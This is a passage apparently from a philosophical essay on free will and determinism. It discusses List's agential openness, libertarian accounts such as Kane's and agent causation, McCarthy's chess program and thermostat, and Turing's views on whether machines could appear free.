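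List argues that this gives Anna an option, because our best theories of human behaviour require options. Decision theory, for instance, explains what people do by assuming that they pick from a set of possible actions. Adding or removing an action can change what the theory predicts, even if people don't take that action. List thinks we should believe in whatever our best scientific explanations require. That is why we believe in electrons, and he thinks we should believe in options for the same reason.

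### Whether the openness is only ignorance

Gebharter built his model to refute List. If determinism is true, Anna is in one particular physical history. If that history is B, then B should have probability 1 and the others 0, which leaves a single agential history, in which her hand stays down. The figures of 0.375 and 0.625 describe only what someone who does not know her physical state should expect. They might explain why Anna feels free, but List set out to show that she *is* free.

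Jesús Zamora made much the same point in a comment on the Brains Blog post *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, in which List explains his view. A full description of today's weather may not settle whether it will rain tomorrow. We infer from this only that the description is incomplete, not that the atmosphere has several possible futures.

In the post itself, List replies that he has already granted the point behind this sort of objection, that the physical state fixes everything that happens. But he defines openness at the agential level without mentioning physical states, so he thinks facts about those states cannot show that openness is unreal. He also argues that there may be no fundamental level. He and Marcus Pivato have described an imaginary world with infinitely many levels, deterministic at the even-numbered ones and indeterministic at the odd-numbered ones. Nobody in that world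 could say whether it was deterministic overall. This is coherent, but it does not seem to help Anna, because some lower level would still always fix what she was going to do.

Wright (2022), in *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, accepts that the two-level model is consistent but argues that physical facts do limit what people can do. Suppose determinism is true, and on Friday you say that you could go to Manchester on Saturday. In fact you stay in London. Wright's argument goes roughly like this:

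1. Given determinism, the atoms in your body could not have been anywhere but London on Saturday.
2. If your atoms could not have been anywhere else, your body could not have been anywhere else.
3. If your body could not have been anywhere else, you could not have gone to Manchester.
4. So you could not have gone to Manchester.

List would reject (2), because it moves from what is physically possible for atoms to what is possible at the level of agents. Wright defends (2) with the example of a device that fires atoms at a slit. If an atom goes through, a red light comes on, and if it hits the surrounding surface, a green light comes on. The device is deterministic, but it looks the same before every firing, so on List's definition either light could come on. Now suppose a detector measures one atom's velocity after its release and shows that the atom will go through. Wright thinks it would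 be very hard to keep saying the green light could come on this time.

That seems right about the lights, but it is less clear about people. If a perfect brain scan showed that a friend was going to stay in London, we might still say that she could go to Manchester. But we would probably mean that she would get there if she decided to go, which is the "would have, if" reading List hoped to avoid. Peck argues in *A Critique of Compatibilist-Libertarianism* that List is still committed to this ordinary compatibilist kind of possibility.

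### Why a coin does not choose

Wright's device has the openness that List describes, and so does a tossed coin, since the coin looks the same in the hand whether it is going to land heads or tails, but neither chooses anything. List answers that alternative possibilities are only one of his three conditions, and that a coin has no beliefs or goals. He adds that openness at the agential level is not randomness, because when we explain what people do, we distinguish the options they have from the one they take, and they often take it for good reasons. Martin Luther supposedly said "I can do no other" when he refused to take back his criticism of the Church. On List's account, Luther could have taken it back, but only refusing fitted his convictions, so his refusal was not random.

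This deals with the coin, but it relies on two senses of "open". In the two-level model, an action is open if the agent's whole agential state, including beliefs and desires, can lead to it. In decision theory, an action is open if it belongs to the set from which the agent picks, even if the agent's preferences guarantee that the agent will not pick it. Greedy John has two actions open to him in the second sense but only one in the first, because his beliefs and preferences, together with McCarthy's formulas, determine which one he picks.

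List accepts that determinism at the level of psychology would rule out free will. He thinks we are unlikely to discover such determinism, because genes, upbringing and similar factors explain only part of the variation in people's behaviour, and because people sometimes act against their own preferences. His view makes free will depend on what psychology finds. If a person's beliefs and desires settled everything she did, List would have to say that she had no free will, although it seems more natural to say that she chose very consistently.

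Openness and causal control are also in some tension. Once Anna intends to raise her hand, causal control requires her hand to go up reliably. Any branching in her agential history that matters must therefore come before she forms the intention. But then her prior beliefs and desires do not fix which intention she forms, and it is not clear why that should make the vote more her own.

### Free will without responsibility

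*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 paper by two philosophers of science at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, makes a different criticism. It argues that List's conditions are necessary for free will but do not amount to it, and it distinguishes three levels:

- **Functional autonomy** is the flexible pursuit of fixed goals without people intervening along the way. Self-driving cars have it.
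- **Strong free will** also requires the ability to revise one's ultimate goals on the basis of values.
- **Moral responsibility** requires, in addition, sensitivity to norms and the ability to reflect on one's reasons.

The paper argues that what List calls free will is functional autonomy. It argues that revising one's ultimate goals requires consciousness and emotions such as guilt and pride, because a being without feelings cannot care about values. No current AI system meets this requirement. The paper also warns that if people come to believe that complex AI systems have free will, developers may escape blame by saying that the system made the decision.

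List can agree with the paper that no current system deserves blame, because he treats free will as necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility. The practical worry is reasonable, but developers would not be excused even if the system did decide. If an employee decides to cut corners because the company rewards it, the company is still at fault. The paper is also wrong to say that List gives higher-level states no causal power, since his third condition requires them to have it.

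People who never question their ultimate goals still choose what to have for lunch. So although Greedy John cannot question his greed and a chess program cannot evaluate whether winning is worthwhile, the ability to revise one's goals seems to matter more for responsibility than for choice.

Wright also thinks that List's argument doesn't establish responsibility, but for a reason unrelated to consciousness. A theory can explain a practice without justifying it, as when an anthropologist explains an ancient ritual in terms of what people believed. Similarly, decision theory may need options to explain how people behave, but those options may not be enough to make blame fair. This objection is good if free will has to be whatever makes people responsible, but it is weaker against the more modest claim that people have options and choose between them.

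### The chess program and the thermostat

A typical chess program lists the legal moves, scores each by looking ahead, and plays the one with the highest score. McCarthy considers this a minimal kind of free will. He thinks that free will comes in degrees, with none in a car, a little in a chess program and a lot in a human being. Human players compare the consequences of moves in detail, not just their scores. They can also think about their options as a set. For example, they may notice that a position is "cramped", meaning that few moves are not disastrous, and try to cramp their opponent's position. McCarthy wants to find the simplest system that has free will, and disagrees with Dennett's view that such a system must be complex.

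List agrees that we can describe a chess computer as considering options and picking the best. But he thinks we could describe it equally well without mentioning options or goals, as a system that is always in one of the possible board positions, with a rule that assigns a next position to each. He therefore concludes that attributing free will to the computer would be over-interpreting it. He thinks we should attribute free will only when treating a system as something that chooses gives a clearly better explanation of it. Dennett holds that a successful explanation of this kind is what makes something an agent, whereas List considers it only evidence, in the way that a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive.

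It is easy to say that such a rule exists but much harder to write it down, because nobody could list the program's reply to every position in the full game. In practice, we would say that the program plays whichever move its search scores highest, and that description still refers to the moves it did not play. List mentions a version of this objection in a footnote but does not settle it. He also says that we could attribute free will to an AI system so complex that explaining it without beliefs and goals is infeasible in practice. A strong chess program seems to come closer to this standard than he allows, although a program for noughts and crosses does not.

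McCarthy and List would both deny free will to an ordinary thermostat, but for different reasons. McCarthy said that a thermostat has beliefs, but he held that a system that only reacts directly to its situation has no free will. A thermostat turns the heating on whenever the room is colder than the setting, without working out what would happen if it did not. List says that we could describe the thermostat as "believing" that the room is too cold and "choosing" to heat it, but that the mechanical explanation works well and is arguably simpler.

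Their accounts differ on whether a slightly more complex thermostat would have free will. This thermostat would calculate how warm the room would be in an hour with the heating on and with it off, then do whichever would bring the room closer to the target. It would be about as simple as greedy John, so McCarthy would have to say that it has free will. List would presumably say that it does not, because we can still explain it easily as a mechanism. Most people would probably agree with List that the words "free will" don't apply. It is less absurd to say that the thermostat *chooses*, because it has two options in McCarthy and Hayes's sense and its own comparison of them determines which one it takes.

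If a thermostat chooses when it switches the heating on or off, then a system wholly driven by prior causes can choose. Someone who thinks this makes the concept of choice too broad has to say what the thermostat lacks. It might lack feelings, or goals that matter to it, but neither has any obvious connection with determinism. Determinism prevents choice only if choosing requires options that remain open given the entire past and all the laws of nature.

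## Whether randomness can make behaviour a choice

Libertarians about free will think that people make choices, and that choosing requires options that the past and the laws of nature leave open, so they need determinism to be false. But indeterminism alone does not produce choice. Even if nothing determines whether a radioactive atom will decay in the next minute, nobody concludes that the atom chooses. Libertarians have to explain how a person's undetermined decision differs from the atom's decay. Many of their critics think they can't, and that chance takes away control.

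### Hobart's demon

The American philosopher Dickinson Miller published a classic version of this charge, *Free Will as Involving Determination and Inconceivable Without It*, under the pen name Hobart (1934). He starts from praise and blame. When we reproach ourselves, we call ourselves thoughtless or selfish, which means we think the act came from a fault in our character. If it came from nothing in us, there would be nothing to reproach. Hobart argues that to the extent a decision is undetermined, it does not arise from what the person is or cares about. He compares it to a decision put into the person's mind by a "freakish demon", or to the person's legs carrying him somewhere he did not want to go.

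Hobart does not claim that determinism is true. He allows that human behaviour may contain small undetermined swerves, but he counts every swerve as a loss of freedom.

He is right that an act has to come from a person to be that person's choice. But he assumes that an undetermined act comes from nothing, when causes may make their effects likely without guaranteeing them. Suppose Elena has strong reasons to accept a job and weaker reasons to refuse it, and that these make it 80% likely that she will accept. If she accepts, her reasons for accepting caused her decision, even though they might not have. Unlike the man whose legs run away with him, who is doing something he does not want to do, Elena has reasons for whatever she does. But she had both sets of reasons all along, and we have not yet explained why she acted on one rather than the other.

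### The Mind argument

Van Inwagen gave the name "the *Mind* argument" to a family of arguments like Hobart's. As *Van Inwagen’s Libertarianism* (2012) explains, *Mind* is the philosophy journal that often published them. Shabo, in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, quotes a short version that van Inwagen gave in 2002. It goes roughly like this:

1. If indeterminism matters to free will, that is because acts cannot be free unless they, or their immediate causes, are undetermined.
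2. If an agent's acts are undetermined, how the agent acts on a given occasion is a matter of chance.
3. If how an agent acts is a matter of chance, the agent does not have free will.
4. So if indeterminism matters to free will, nobody has free will.

Van Inwagen's own Consequence Argument implies that indeterminism does matter. He still believes that we have free will, so he thinks at least one of the arguments must contain a mistake. He cannot find it, and he concludes that free will is a mystery.

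Laura Ekstrom thinks the mistake lies in the ambiguity of the word "chance". If it means only that the act had a probability below 1, (2) is true of acts that have probabilities, but a libertarian has no reason to accept (3). If it means that the act happened without intention or purpose, (3) is plausible but (2) is false, because people can do undetermined things on purpose. This seems to me a fair objection to the argument as it stands, but van Inwagen has another way to support it.

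### Replaying a decision

Suppose Alice is deciding whether to lie or tell the truth, nothing determines what she will do, and she tells the truth. God then returns the universe to exactly the state it was in just before she decided and lets it run again, a thousand times. In the figures that *Van Inwagen’s Libertarianism* quotes, which seem to include the original decision, Alice has told the truth 53 times and lied 48 times after a hundred replays. After a thousand, she has told the truth 493 times and lied 508 times. Van Inwagen thinks that anyone watching would become convinced that the next result was a matter of chance.

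Speaks (2009), in *van Inwagen’s criticism of agent-causal theories*, sets the argument out in steps, which come to this:

1. If Alice's decision is undetermined, the state of the universe just before it is consistent with her lying and with her telling the truth.
2. So if God replayed the decision thousands of times, she would sometimes lie and sometimes tell the truth.
3. Just before replay number 5,087, it is random which she will do.
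4. If it is random on that replay, it was random the first time.
5. Whether it was random the first time does not depend on God's replaying it later.
6. So Alice's actual decision was random, and therefore not free.

Step (3) is the doubtful one. If Alice had the control that libertarians say she has, her decisions would still vary between replays, because that control is supposed to let her choose either way from the same starting point. Pruss (2022) lists three results we might see: the proportion of each choice settles at a figure between 0 and 1, she makes the same choice every time, or the proportion keeps changing. If she made the same choice every time, we would suspect that something had determined it. If a settled proportion also counts against her freedom, the experiment was unlikely to support her freedom.

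Most critics had accepted that Alice's two options have probabilities and had argued about whether this makes her unfree. Lara Buchak, in *Free Acts and Chance*, objects that nothing justifies these probabilities. If every replay has the same probability of a lie, and the replays don't influence each other, the proportion of lies will almost certainly settle near that probability. But an event can be undetermined without having any probability, as Norton's ball on the dome seems to be. If Alice's decision is like that, we have no reason to expect the proportion of lies after a thousand replays to resemble the proportion after a hundred.

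This is a good answer to the replay argument, because the steady ratio is much of what makes that argument persuasive. But quantum mechanics, the usual source of indeterminism in these theories, supplies probabilities, so a decision without one would need a kind of indeterminism that physics does not obviously support. It is also unclear why a decision without a probability should be more up to Alice than one with a probability of a half.

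Shabo tries to make van Inwagen's point without using the word "chance". In his example, Clara can accept a bet by turning a key on a machine called the Randomizer, which uses quantum events to light either a red lamp or a white one. It is up to her whether a lamp lights, but not which one. Scientists have hidden a "Mini-randomizer" in her head. If it activates just before she decides whether to turn the key, it scrambles the signals involved in her deliberation and leaves her brain equally likely to go either way. It works only half the time. By coincidence, when it fails, her own deliberation also leaves the two decisions equally likely.

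According to Shabo, when the device works, Clara's decision is no more up to her than the colour of the lamp. When the device fails, her decision is no more up to her than when it works. So an ordinary undetermined decision is no more up to her than the colour of the lamp.

The obvious difference is that Clara decides for her own reasons only when the device fails. Shabo accepts this but replies that it does not make it up to her which set of reasons prevails. A compatibilist can be satisfied with the difference and say that Clara chose if her own weighing of reasons produced the decision, but not if a device bypassed it. Libertarians require more, because they think choosing also involves a power over the outcome of the weighing.

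### Two worlds that differ only in the choice

Alfred Mele has discussed a version of the problem that doesn't rely on replays or probabilities, though he rejects its conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* gives the case of someone who decides to steal. If the decision was undetermined, there is a possible world exactly like ours up to that moment in which the same person decides not to. The person has the same character, desires and thoughts in both worlds, so nothing about the person before the decision explains the difference. According to the argument, the difference is therefore a matter of luck, and people are not responsible for what is a matter of luck.

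Buchak's point about probabilities does not help here. One reply, which Christopher Franklin has developed in detail, is that the person's reasons explain the decision. In our world, a desire for money raised the probability of stealing and caused the decision to steal. In the other world, a desire to act rightly raised the probability of refraining and caused the decision to refrain. That explains each decision, but I don't think it explains why the person stole *rather than* refrained, because both desires were present in both worlds.

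Mele himself replies that people gradually come to influence their own probabilities. Someone who has often given in to temptation may be responsible for now being likely to give in again. This influence has to start somewhere, and Mele thinks it starts in young children, who are responsible for very little. It is plausible that a small boy who decides not to snatch his sister's toy deserves some credit, even if there was a chance until then that he would take it. But we would give him the same credit if his affection for his sister had determined his decision, so we cannot tell from the example what the chance of deciding otherwise contributed.

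The luck argument is also mainly about responsibility. In both worlds the person considers two options and takes one for a reason, which looks like choosing even if the difference between the worlds is luck. Chance does not seem to prevent a choice that reasons would otherwise have produced. But libertarians need more than this, because they say a choice is free only if its outcome was open.

### Chance before the decision

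In *two-stage models*, chance affects which thoughts and options occur to someone, and the person's judgment then selects among them. Many histories credit William James with the first such model, in an 1884 lecture. James's own example fits the description badly, because he left the choice itself to chance when he imagined walking home along either Divinity Avenue or Oxford Street.

Dennett described a clearer case in 1978, in which a partly undetermined process generates considerations and the agent discards the irrelevant ones, then reasons from the rest to a decision. In 2009 the neurobiologist Martin Heisenberg proposed that animals, whose nervous systems are noisy, similarly combine random activity with selection.

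Suppose Paul is wondering whether to move to Leeds, and it is undetermined whether he will remember that an old friend lives there. If he remembers, he will judge it best to move and will do so; otherwise he will stay. Mele has worked out a theory of this kind, in which chance affects whether a belief comes to mind only when the person would not control this even in a deterministic world. Paul therefore loses little or no control. His judgment still controls his decision in the ordinary way, which Mele calls "proximal control". He also gains what Mele calls "ultimate control", because no set of conditions wholly outside him guarantees the decision at any time before he makes it.

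Two-stage models deal well with Hobart's demon. Paul can examine a stray memory before he acts on it, so the memory is not an alien force. But once the memory has arrived or failed to arrive, the rest of the process may be as determined as the calculations of greedy John, McCarthy's imaginary agent who always takes the option with more money. If a determined selection is not a choice, it does not become one because some of its inputs were random.

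The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the problem precise with a principle much like van Inwagen's rule beta. It is not up to Paul whether he remembers his friend, or whether he will move if he remembers, so by the principle it is not up to him whether he moves. Defending a two-stage model as a theory of free will apparently requires rejecting the principle. But incompatibilists often rely on such a principle to argue that determinism rules out free will, so if it is rejected, it is unclear why Paul needed any indeterminism. Dennett, a compatibilist, never thought Paul needed it. He was offering libertarians a better place to put the indeterminism they wanted.

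### Chance in the decision itself

Robert Kane, the best-known recent defender of a libertarian theory without special causes, located the chance in the decision itself. He thought that some free acts can be determined. A kind person's character may leave her no alternative to helping a friend, but she can still be responsible for helping, provided she partly formed that character through earlier undetermined choices. Kane called these choices "self-forming" and thought they typically occur when someone is torn between options.

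Kane's main example is a businesswoman on her way to work who sees that someone needs help after an assault. She believes she ought to stop, but her career gives her a reason to hurry on. In his earlier account, Kane said that she makes an effort to resist temptation, and that this effort has no exact strength, just as a particle in quantum physics may have no exact position, so it is undetermined whether the effort succeeds. But an undetermined success can still be something a person does. A man who hits a glass tabletop to break it may well be responsible for breaking it, even if it was undetermined whether it would break.

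That covers the case where she stops to help. If she hurries on, her effort has failed, and the failure seems merely to have happened to her. Kane therefore came to say that she makes two efforts at once, one to decide to stop and one to decide to go on. Whichever decision she makes, she succeeds at something she was trying to do, for a reason she had. By deciding, she also comes to want that option more than the other.

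One objection is that it's unclear what it would mean to try to make a particular decision. People try to decide *whether* to stop, but trying to decide *to* stop sounds like having decided already, and trying to make two incompatible decisions at once sounds irrational. Perhaps talk of trying to make both decisions is just an odd way of describing being torn.

We hold the man responsible for breaking the glass table because we assume that he was free when he hit it. So the businesswoman's efforts must also be free if they are to make her decision free, and Kane must explain what makes them free. He answered that they come from a character that her earlier free choices helped to form, and that she will endorse whichever decision results. But no earlier free choices had shaped her character when she made her first self-forming choices, and an endorsement given afterwards cannot explain the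 control she had at the time.

Kane also objected to comparing two worlds in which the same effort leads to different decisions. He argued that if the effort has no exact strength, no effort in another world can be exactly the same. Mele and Ishtiyaque Haji replied that the worlds need only be as alike as such efforts allow. The objection can also be made without a second world, since nothing before the decision explains why the agent went one way rather than the other.

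I think Kane does answer Hobart, because neither outcome would be foreign to the agent. But he has not shown that she controls which outcome occurs. A woman who owns and has trained two horses in a race will be pleased if either wins, but she does not pick which one does.

### The disappearing agent

In *Responsibility, Agency, and the Disappearing Agent Objection*, Pereboom thinks that framing the problem as one of luck obscures the real difficulty with theories like Kane's. These theories hold that only events, including mental events such as having a desire or noticing a reason, cause decisions. Suppose an agent's moral reasons favour one decision, her self-interest favours the other, and the two are equally strong. The events then leave each decision equally likely, so they do not settle which one she makes. Nothing else settles it either, because on these theories only events can cause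 anything. The agent therefore seems to disappear, in the sense that she does not settle which decision is made.

Mark Balaguer illustrates such a decision with Ralph, who is torn between staying in Mayberry, where he could marry Robbi Anna, and moving to New York, where he might star on Broadway. He just decides on New York. Balaguer accepts that if the decision were replayed a hundred times, Ralph would choose New York in about half of the replays. But he says that Ralph makes the choice in every replay, consciously and for his own reasons, and that we could not hope for more control over a torn decision. Clarke similarly suggests that Ralph settles the matter by making the decision, since nothing earlier had settled it and nothing more is needed once he has decided.

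Pereboom replies that this uses "settle" in a different sense. He means exercising control, which libertarians like Kane say consists in causing things. Ralph's decision does not cause itself. Its causes are his desires and beliefs, which were as likely to produce the opposite decision. Mele points out that Sam, not his intentions, still sinks a free throw in basketball. Pereboom agrees that we should keep talking that way, but says that if Sam's causing something consists only of events causing it, the same problem arises once we list those events.

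Unlike Steward, Pereboom thinks that an agent can settle things in a deterministic world. On his view, she does so if her reasons cause her action and their absence would not have caused it. If her reasons are tied, she can use some mental equivalent of throwing dice. So he thinks indeterminism can leave a torn agent without a kind of control that a determined agent may have.

But if Ralph were causally determined and broke the tie with a mental dice throw, he would not control how the dice landed, and most of us would still say that he chose New York. If so, a person can choose between equally good options without settling the matter in Pereboom's sense. His objection is stronger when the reasons are unequal, because a causally determined person's reasons can settle the matter, whereas Elena's reasons for taking the job only make it likely that she will.

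### The agent as a cause

If earlier events don't settle what a person decides, perhaps the person does. According to *agent-causal* theories, which go back at least to George Berkeley and Thomas Reid in the eighteenth century, a person can cause a decision in a way that can't be reduced to events causing it. The person is a lasting thing, not an event, and nothing causes the person to cause the decision.

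The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates one version with Leo, who is deciding whether to lie. His reasons to tell the truth have some chance of causing a decision to tell it, and his reasons to lie have some chance of causing a decision to lie. But neither decision will happen unless Leo himself causes it. When he decides to tell the truth, his reasons help to cause the decision, and he determines which of the two it is. This version avoids an objection to older ones, which gave reasons no causal role and so struggled to explain how anyone acts *for* a reason.

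Van Inwagen thinks the replay argument works just as well against these theories. In the version Speaks sets out, Alice causes one of two events in her brain, one of which would make her lie and the other tell the truth. Over many replays she sometimes causes one and sometimes the other, so which will come next still looks random. The two-worlds argument also applies, because there is a world just like ours until Leo causes a decision to lie.

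Defenders answer that Leo's two worlds differ in how he uses his power, so the difference is not luck. Pereboom finds this answer convincing, although he does not believe that we have such powers. The conclusion follows if Leo's causing a decision is an exercise of control. But critics want an explanation of why it is, and calling Leo the cause does not explain what he does differently in the two worlds, apart from causing different decisions.

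The theory also has to fit with physics. Pereboom imagines a large number of possible actions, each of which includes a physical event with a probability of about 0.32. Physics predicts that about 32% of these events will happen. If free agents settle whether the events happen, and nothing makes the agents follow the probabilities, a rate of about 32% would be a wild coincidence. A different rate would break the statistical patterns we expect from physics, and nobody has found evidence of that happening in brains.

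A defender could say that the match is no coincidence, because the 0.32 already reflects how strongly the agents' reasons incline them. This is reasonable, but then the reasons explain the probabilities, which in turn explain the long-run pattern. The agent contributes only to single cases, where nothing could distinguish its contribution from chance.

Some philosophers now hold that causation by things is ordinary. When water dissolves sugar, they think, the water is as basic a cause as any event in it. This makes agent causation less mysterious but also less special, since an electron could then be an undetermined cause of what it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that purposes may distinguish a free agent from an electron. If so, a determined agent could also have what makes Leo a chooser.

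### Replacing the random source

One way to find out what chance contributes is to remove it and change nothing else. Imagine two businesswomen who are alike in all but one respect. Whenever Anna's brain needs an undetermined event, a truly random source supplies it. Beth's brain has a pseudo-random generator instead, whose seed someone fixed before she was born. Everything else about both women is determined. By an enormous coincidence, the source and the generator produce the same values throughout the women's lives.

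Anna and Beth have the same thoughts and make the same decisions for the same reasons. No observer could tell them apart by their behaviour. Alan Turing gave the similar example of a machine that follows the digits of pi, which can pass for one with a random element. If Anna chooses and Beth does not, Anna must have some control that Beth lacks.

On a two-stage model, the same ideas come to both women in the same order, and each examines them equally well. Beth has all of Anna's proximal control. She lacks ultimate control in Mele's sense, because the seed and other conditions from before her birth guaranteed her decisions. Anna's ultimate control is only the absence of such a guarantee, and it does not let her do anything with her ideas that Beth cannot do with hers.

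Beth loses more on Kane's theory. Both women stop to help after the same struggle, and both succeed at something they were trying to do. But Anna formed her own character, while Beth never made a self-forming choice and so is not ultimately responsible for anything. Dennett similarly objected that, on Kane's theory, a person who happened never to make a self-forming choice would lack free will while seeming just like everybody else.

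An agent-causal theorist will object to the test's description of Anna, because if she is free, her decisions come from her and not from a random source. Replacing her contribution with a generator would remove the only thing that made the decisions hers. The theory therefore passes the test more easily than the others, since it implies that Beth has lost everything that matters. But it assumes that the agent's contribution differs from chance, and comparing Anna with Beth gives us no way to find the difference.

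Most compatibilists will say that Beth has lost nothing. That seems right on List's view, because the seed is not part of her psychological state, so her options are as open in his sense as Anna's are. It is less clear on Hobart's view. The generator in Beth's head is fully determined, but it has nothing to do with what she cares about, and if it overrode her reasons, she would lose as much control as she would to true chance. A person loses control when a cause bypasses their reasons, whether or not that cause is random, so Hobart was wrong to blame the lack of determination.

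Incompatibilists can reply that two people may behave alike and still have different abilities. Suppose that John is happy to stay in the locked room instead of wondering whether to leave. He would stay even if the door were unlocked, but the lock still takes away his ability to leave. Likewise, if God replayed Beth's and Anna's lives, Beth would do the same thing every time and Anna would not. Anna could have hurried on, even though she never did.

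The reply is correct that matching behaviour does not prove matching abilities. But John can use an unlocked door, because he would get out if he decided to leave. Anna cannot use her random source in that way, because her decision depends on the value it produces and she has no say in that value. Anna's life, unlike Beth's, could have gone differently from the same past, but Anna was no more able than Beth to make it do so. Adding a random source would not make Beth choose if she does not choose already. If Anna does choose, it is because of how she considers her options and acts on her reasons, and Beth does that too.

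## Unpredictability and the appearance of choice

Beth's pseudo-random generator is completely determined, yet she is as hard to predict as Anna, which may be why she seems to choose. A chess program's move can look like a decision to a beginner and like the result of a calculation to the programmer who has just read through its search. If we call behaviour a choice whenever we cannot predict it, then whether something chooses depends as much on our ignorance as on the thing itself. Some readers attribute a similar view to Turing, although he began with a very different one.

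### From spirit to roulette wheels

As a young man, Turing argued in a short essay, "Nature of Spirit", that a will can move atoms. According to the Old Shirburnian Society's *Alan Turing and the ‘Nature of Spirit’*, he wrote it in about April 1932 while staying with the family of Christopher Morcom, a school friend who had died at 18. Turing wrote that science used to hold that complete knowledge of the universe at one moment would let us predict its whole future. But our instruments are themselves made of atoms and electrons, he argued, so we cannot know the exact state of atoms and electrons. He concluded that our actions are not predestined as eclipses are. He believed that a will acts on the atoms in some part of the brain and that the rest of the body amplifies the effect. He thought spirit probably affects other atoms too, but they have no amplifier and so "seem to be regulated by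 pure chance".

Much of this resembles *The Nature of the Physical World* (1928) by the astronomer Arthur Eddington, which Turing had borrowed from his school library for nearly three months in all. Eddington argued that quantum physics had freed science from deterministic laws, and that a mental decision directly settles what certain atoms in the brain do. But Eddington claimed that nothing in the past fixes the future, whereas Turing argues in his essay only that nobody could find out enough to predict it. A chaotic billiard table is unpredictable in Turing's sense, even though its motion is fully determined.

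In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing describes a computer whose instructions sometimes involve throwing a die, or an equivalent electronic process, and using the result. People sometimes say that such a machine has free will, he notes, "though I would not use this phrase myself". He does not explain why, but his next sentence may contain a reason. He points out that observers cannot normally tell whether a machine has a random element, because a machine that bases its choices on the digits of π has a similar effect.

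A toy car could be programmed to turn right at each junction if the next decimal of π is odd and left if it is even. The decimals begin 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, so the car goes right, left, right, right, right, left, left. Most people would find no pattern however long they watched. Someone who recognised the digits could then predict every turn, though the car would still be following the same rule.

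Turing set up a small program on the computer at Manchester that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one. He used the program against the argument that humans cannot be machines because no complete set of laws governs their behaviour. Failing to find such laws by watching people does not show that there are none, since the Manchester program followed laws that no amount of watching would have revealed.

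### The 1951 broadcast

Turing's fullest statement on free will comes in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk that BBC Radio broadcast in May 1951. He argues that a suitably programmed computer could imitate a brain, and then raises a difficulty. Behaving like a brain seems to involve free will, but a programmed computer's behaviour is "completely determined". He sees two ways out:

- Our feeling of free will is an illusion.
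- We really do have free will, but nothing in our behaviour shows it. In that case a machine that imitates us perfectly is "a mere sham".

Turing says he does not know how anyone could decide between these alternatives. Either way, he thinks, a machine that imitates a brain must *appear* to have free will. Its behaviour could depend on a roulette wheel or a supply of radium, whose atoms decay unpredictably, but this is unnecessary because it is easy to design a machine that looks random to anyone who does not know how it works.

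Turing's list leaves out compatibilism, the answer that most philosophers now give. It is also odd to suggest that a machine will look free if it looks random, since a person who turned left and right as the toy car does would seem confused or ill. Turing knew this, because in 1950 he had described intelligent behaviour as a slight departure from the complete discipline of a calculation, but not one that produces random behaviour. In the broadcast he adds that a random element does not solve the main problem of how to program a machine to think, but gives us a hint that we should not always expect to know what the machine will do.

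### Lovelace and Jefferson

Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that he designed but never completed, "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do whatever we know how to order it to do. In the broadcast, Turing accepts this as a description of how people used computers then, with a mathematician planning every step in advance. But he denies that a machine can do *only* what we know how to order. We can give orders without knowing what they will lead to, just as someone can plant a seed without understanding germination. If a program did something interesting that nobody had anticipated, he would be inclined to say that the machine had originated something.

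In his 1950 paper, Turing considers the complaint that machines never surprise us. He replies that they often surprise him, usually because he has done his calculations in a hurry. This is a weak reply, since even a simple device can surprise a careless person. He expects critics to say that the surprise comes from a creative act of his own and is no credit to the machine. He answers that being surprised takes the same creative act whether the cause is a man, a book or a machine. That is true, but a book can surprise a reader without having originated its plot, so a machine's ability to surprise us does not show that it originates anything.

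Turing gives a better answer to Lovelace when he discusses machines that learn. He proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it with rewards, punishments and instruction. Its teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside it. In a 1947 lecture he compared a learning machine to a pupil who has learned much from a master and added much more by his own work. We give the pupil credit for the additions even though the teaching helped to cause them, and Turing asks who can be certain that their own original work did not grow from a seed that someone else planted. The comparison answers Lovelace without relying on the teacher's ignorance, because the additions would still be the pupil's even if the master had guessed what they would be.

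The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson attacked the idea of thinking machines in a lecture in June 1949. Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*, shows that free will was part of his case. Jefferson allowed that reflexes and determinism explain much of what the nervous system does, but he thought they left a "fringe" in which free will may act, and that this fringe grows as nervous systems become more complex. He thought a machine could solve only the problems people gave it, by a method its operator had arranged beforehand. He also said that a machine would not equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and not "by the chance fall of symbols". Jefferson therefore refused to credit the machine with what its rules or chance produced. The same thought underlies the claim that nothing driven wholly by prior causes and chance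 can choose.

Turing took the demand for felt emotions to mean that the only way to know that a machine thinks is to be the machine. He replied that, by the same standard, the only way to know that another person thinks is to be that person, and almost nobody accepts this. He doubted that Jefferson would still dismiss a machine that could discuss its sonnet sensibly under questioning. Proudfoot suggests that Turing could have argued in the same way that either surprising and interesting behaviour is a sign of free will, or the only way to know that someone has free will is to be that person.

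But although being the other person would let me know that I was thinking, it would not let me know that I was free, because Turing himself allows that the feeling of free will may be an illusion. So someone can reject the idea that each of us can be sure only of our own mind without having to treat surprising behaviour as a sign of freedom.

### Two readings of Turing

Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, thinks Turing uses the π machine to show that a deterministic computer can convincingly imitate a brain, even one that is partly random. A random element in the brain would therefore be no obstacle to machine intelligence. On this reading, the computer's appearance of free will is a sham, but we may still reasonably call the computer a brain. This fits Copeland's introduction to *Can Digital Computers Think?*, in which he takes Turing to hold that a machine that imitates the brain's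 intellectual behaviour can properly count as a brain, or as thinking.

Diane Proudfoot disagrees in *Turing and Free Will*. She starts from a 1948 report in which Turing calls intelligence an "emotional concept". Whether we regard something as intelligent, he says, depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. One person may see intelligence in an object, and another may see none because he has found out the rules of its behaviour. Proudfoot thinks Turing saw free will in the same way. Philosophers call such concepts *response-dependent*, and colour is the usual example. On a response-dependent theory, a tomato is red if and only if it looks red to normal people in normal conditions. The tomato is really red even though its atoms have no colour. Likewise, an agent could be free even though everything inside it is determined.

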